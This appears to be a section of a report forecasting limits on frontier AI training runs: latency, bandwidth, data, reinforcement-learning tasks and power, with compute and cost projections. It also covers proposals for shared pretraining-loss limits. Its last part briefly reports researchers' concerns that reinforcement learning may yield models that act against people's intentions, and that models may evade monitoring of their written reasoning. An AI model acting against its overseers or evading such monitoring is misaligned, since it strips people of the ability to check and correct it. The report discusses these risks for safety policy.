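A larger run has more training steps, and each step depends on the result of the last. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, combine their results and update the model. Training on 670 trillion tokens in batches of 1 billion would take 670,000 steps, which leaves under 12 seconds for each step in a 90-day run. Adding chips speeds up the arithmetic but doesn't reduce latency, the time signals take to travel between chips. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size the model learns less from each token.

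Epoch AI estimated that latency would cap training runs on modern GPU systems at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. Even the lower figure is 15 times the compute of a run sized by the hundredfold convention, so latency should not prevent such a run.

Link capacity could be a problem sooner, because no site planned so far could do 2e29 FLOP in a few months. A developer would have to split the run among several sites, each processing part of the batch and then sharing its updates. By the corrected scaling law, the model would have about 50 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, a full set of updates would be 100 terabytes, and sending it within a 12-second step requires a link of almost 70 terabits per second. Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, but either may make training less effective. The tenfold run avoids this problem because it fits on one site.

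### Text and reinforcement-learning tasks

Text could become scarce before power does. *Slowdown After 2028* expects human-written text to run out around 2027 to 2029. By one estimate from late 2024, the shortage would not seriously interfere with runs below 6e27 FLOP, and developers might be able to reach 5e28 FLOP. The tenfold run is just above the first figure, and the 2e29 FLOP run is four times the second.

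A developer that runs out of text can still train a larger model. The penalty for doing so is small for the first tenfold increase in compute and grows with each further tenfold increase, so a lack of text weakens the case for the 2e29 run much more than the case for the tenfold run.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of text. If a quarter of the tenfold run, or 2e27 FLOP, went to reinforcement learning, the number of tasks would depend mainly on how long the attempts were. The scaling law gives this run a model of about 10 trillion parameters. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so the budget pays for 25 trillion tokens. With 16 attempts per task, that is enough for:

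- about 160 million tasks if each attempt takes 10,000 tokens
- about 1.6 million tasks if each attempt takes a million tokens

Developers can reuse tasks and generate many from one environment, but each task needs a working grader. In 2025, Epoch AI thought the pace of building environments probably already kept post-training compute from growing faster than tenfold every four months.

With longer tasks, developers have to build fewer of them, but each attempt takes longer, and adding more chips cannot remove that delay. A million-token attempt takes almost three hours, so fewer than 800 can run one after another in 90 days. Developers can start new attempts before the slow ones finish, but then the model learns from attempts made by an older version of itself.

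### Which limit comes first

The estimates disagree partly because they are about different periods and sizes of run.

| Estimate | Likely first limit | When |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Power, then chip manufacturing | Beyond 2e29 FLOP, around 2030 |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Text, as growth in compute also slows | 2027 to 2029 |
| Gartner, as Amir reports | Power | By 2030 |
| Horton, 2026 | Power | Around 2030 and after |
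| Sevilla, 2026 | Computing capacity for customers | 2026 |

Epoch AI does not expect any of these limits to end the trend before 2030. Its September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, describes growth in compute, data, energy and investment as feasible until then. The most credible reasons it gives for a slowdown are a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

Competition from customers is the most immediate of these limits for the tenfold run, and a developer can overcome it by giving up some revenue. Power is the limit that no developer can get around for the 2e29 run, because even a developer that could buy every chip it wanted would need enough electricity to run them.

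### Forecasts for the next generation

The next table projects training compute and cost beyond GPT-6 if past growth continues, with compute multiplying by 4 to 5 each year and cost by 2.4 to 3.5. It starts from the illustration's figures of 8e26 to 1.6e27 FLOP and a rental price of $0.65 billion to $1.3 billion.

| | September 2027 | September 2028 | September 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3e27 to 8e27 | 1.3e28 to 4e28 | 2e29 to 1e30 |
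| Cost of the final run | $1.6–4.6 billion | $4–16 billion | $22–195 billion |

Starting from 8e26 FLOP, the largest run would reach ten times that size between February and May 2028. The 2030 column is much less believable, because a run of 1e30 FLOP would need about 60 gigawatts of Rubin Ultra racks for 180 days, nearly four times the top of Epoch's range for power. Only the bottom of the column fits that range, unless chips become several times more efficient.

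*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that compute will grow 3 to 4 times more slowly starting sometime between 2027 and 2029. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fourfold a year until the end of 2028 and its growth then slowed that much, it would reach 2e29 FLOP between 2034 and 2035 instead of in 2030.

Forecasts of pretraining loss give an earlier date. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki does not know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. If OpenAI's loss was 0.76 in November 2026 and keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain measured, it will reach 0.70 in April 2027 and 0.68 about two months later. With METR's range for the acceleration, the dates run from March to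 October 2027. At the pace before 2026, OpenAI would not reach 0.70 until the middle of 2029.

Whether a run with ten times the compute would be enough depends on the floor below which scaling can't lower the loss, and that floor is unknown. Hoffmann's exponent implies that such a run would lower a loss of 0.76 to about 0.68 if the floor is 0.5, but only to 0.71 if the floor is 0.6. Better methods could make up the difference, and Pachocki expects advances in pretraining methods as soon as 2027.

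### Limits that developers might accept

Developers may also choose not to build the most capable model they could. Pachocki proposes shared limits on loss, with developers going below each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He thinks limits are needed because he expects today's ways of checking models' alignment to keep getting weaker as loss falls. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman supports shared limits. A limit of 0.70 would rule out the tenfold run if the floor is below about 0.56 and methods stay the same.

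Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomes the idea but objects to relying on loss alone, for three reasons that 凤凰网科技 summarises. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. A developer could change its training to make the measured loss worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Developers held back in pretraining would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

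Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming the limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z could be very capable yet have infinite loss on any text that contains a Z. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover worry more that researchers would keep finding better methods without using them, so a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up with the old trend very quickly. They still support a limit on loss because it would buy time and developers could improve it later, but they would prefer one that also restricted research on pretraining methods.

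Governments could use training compute instead, since it is easier to define, but a threshold set too high excludes capable models. A threshold of 1e26 FLOP would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Since June, the company has recommended that regulation of large developers begin at 1e25 FLOP, half of GPT-4's compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed a pretraining run until January 2027. In backslashN's thread, Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5e27 FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-6 in the 180-day illustration.
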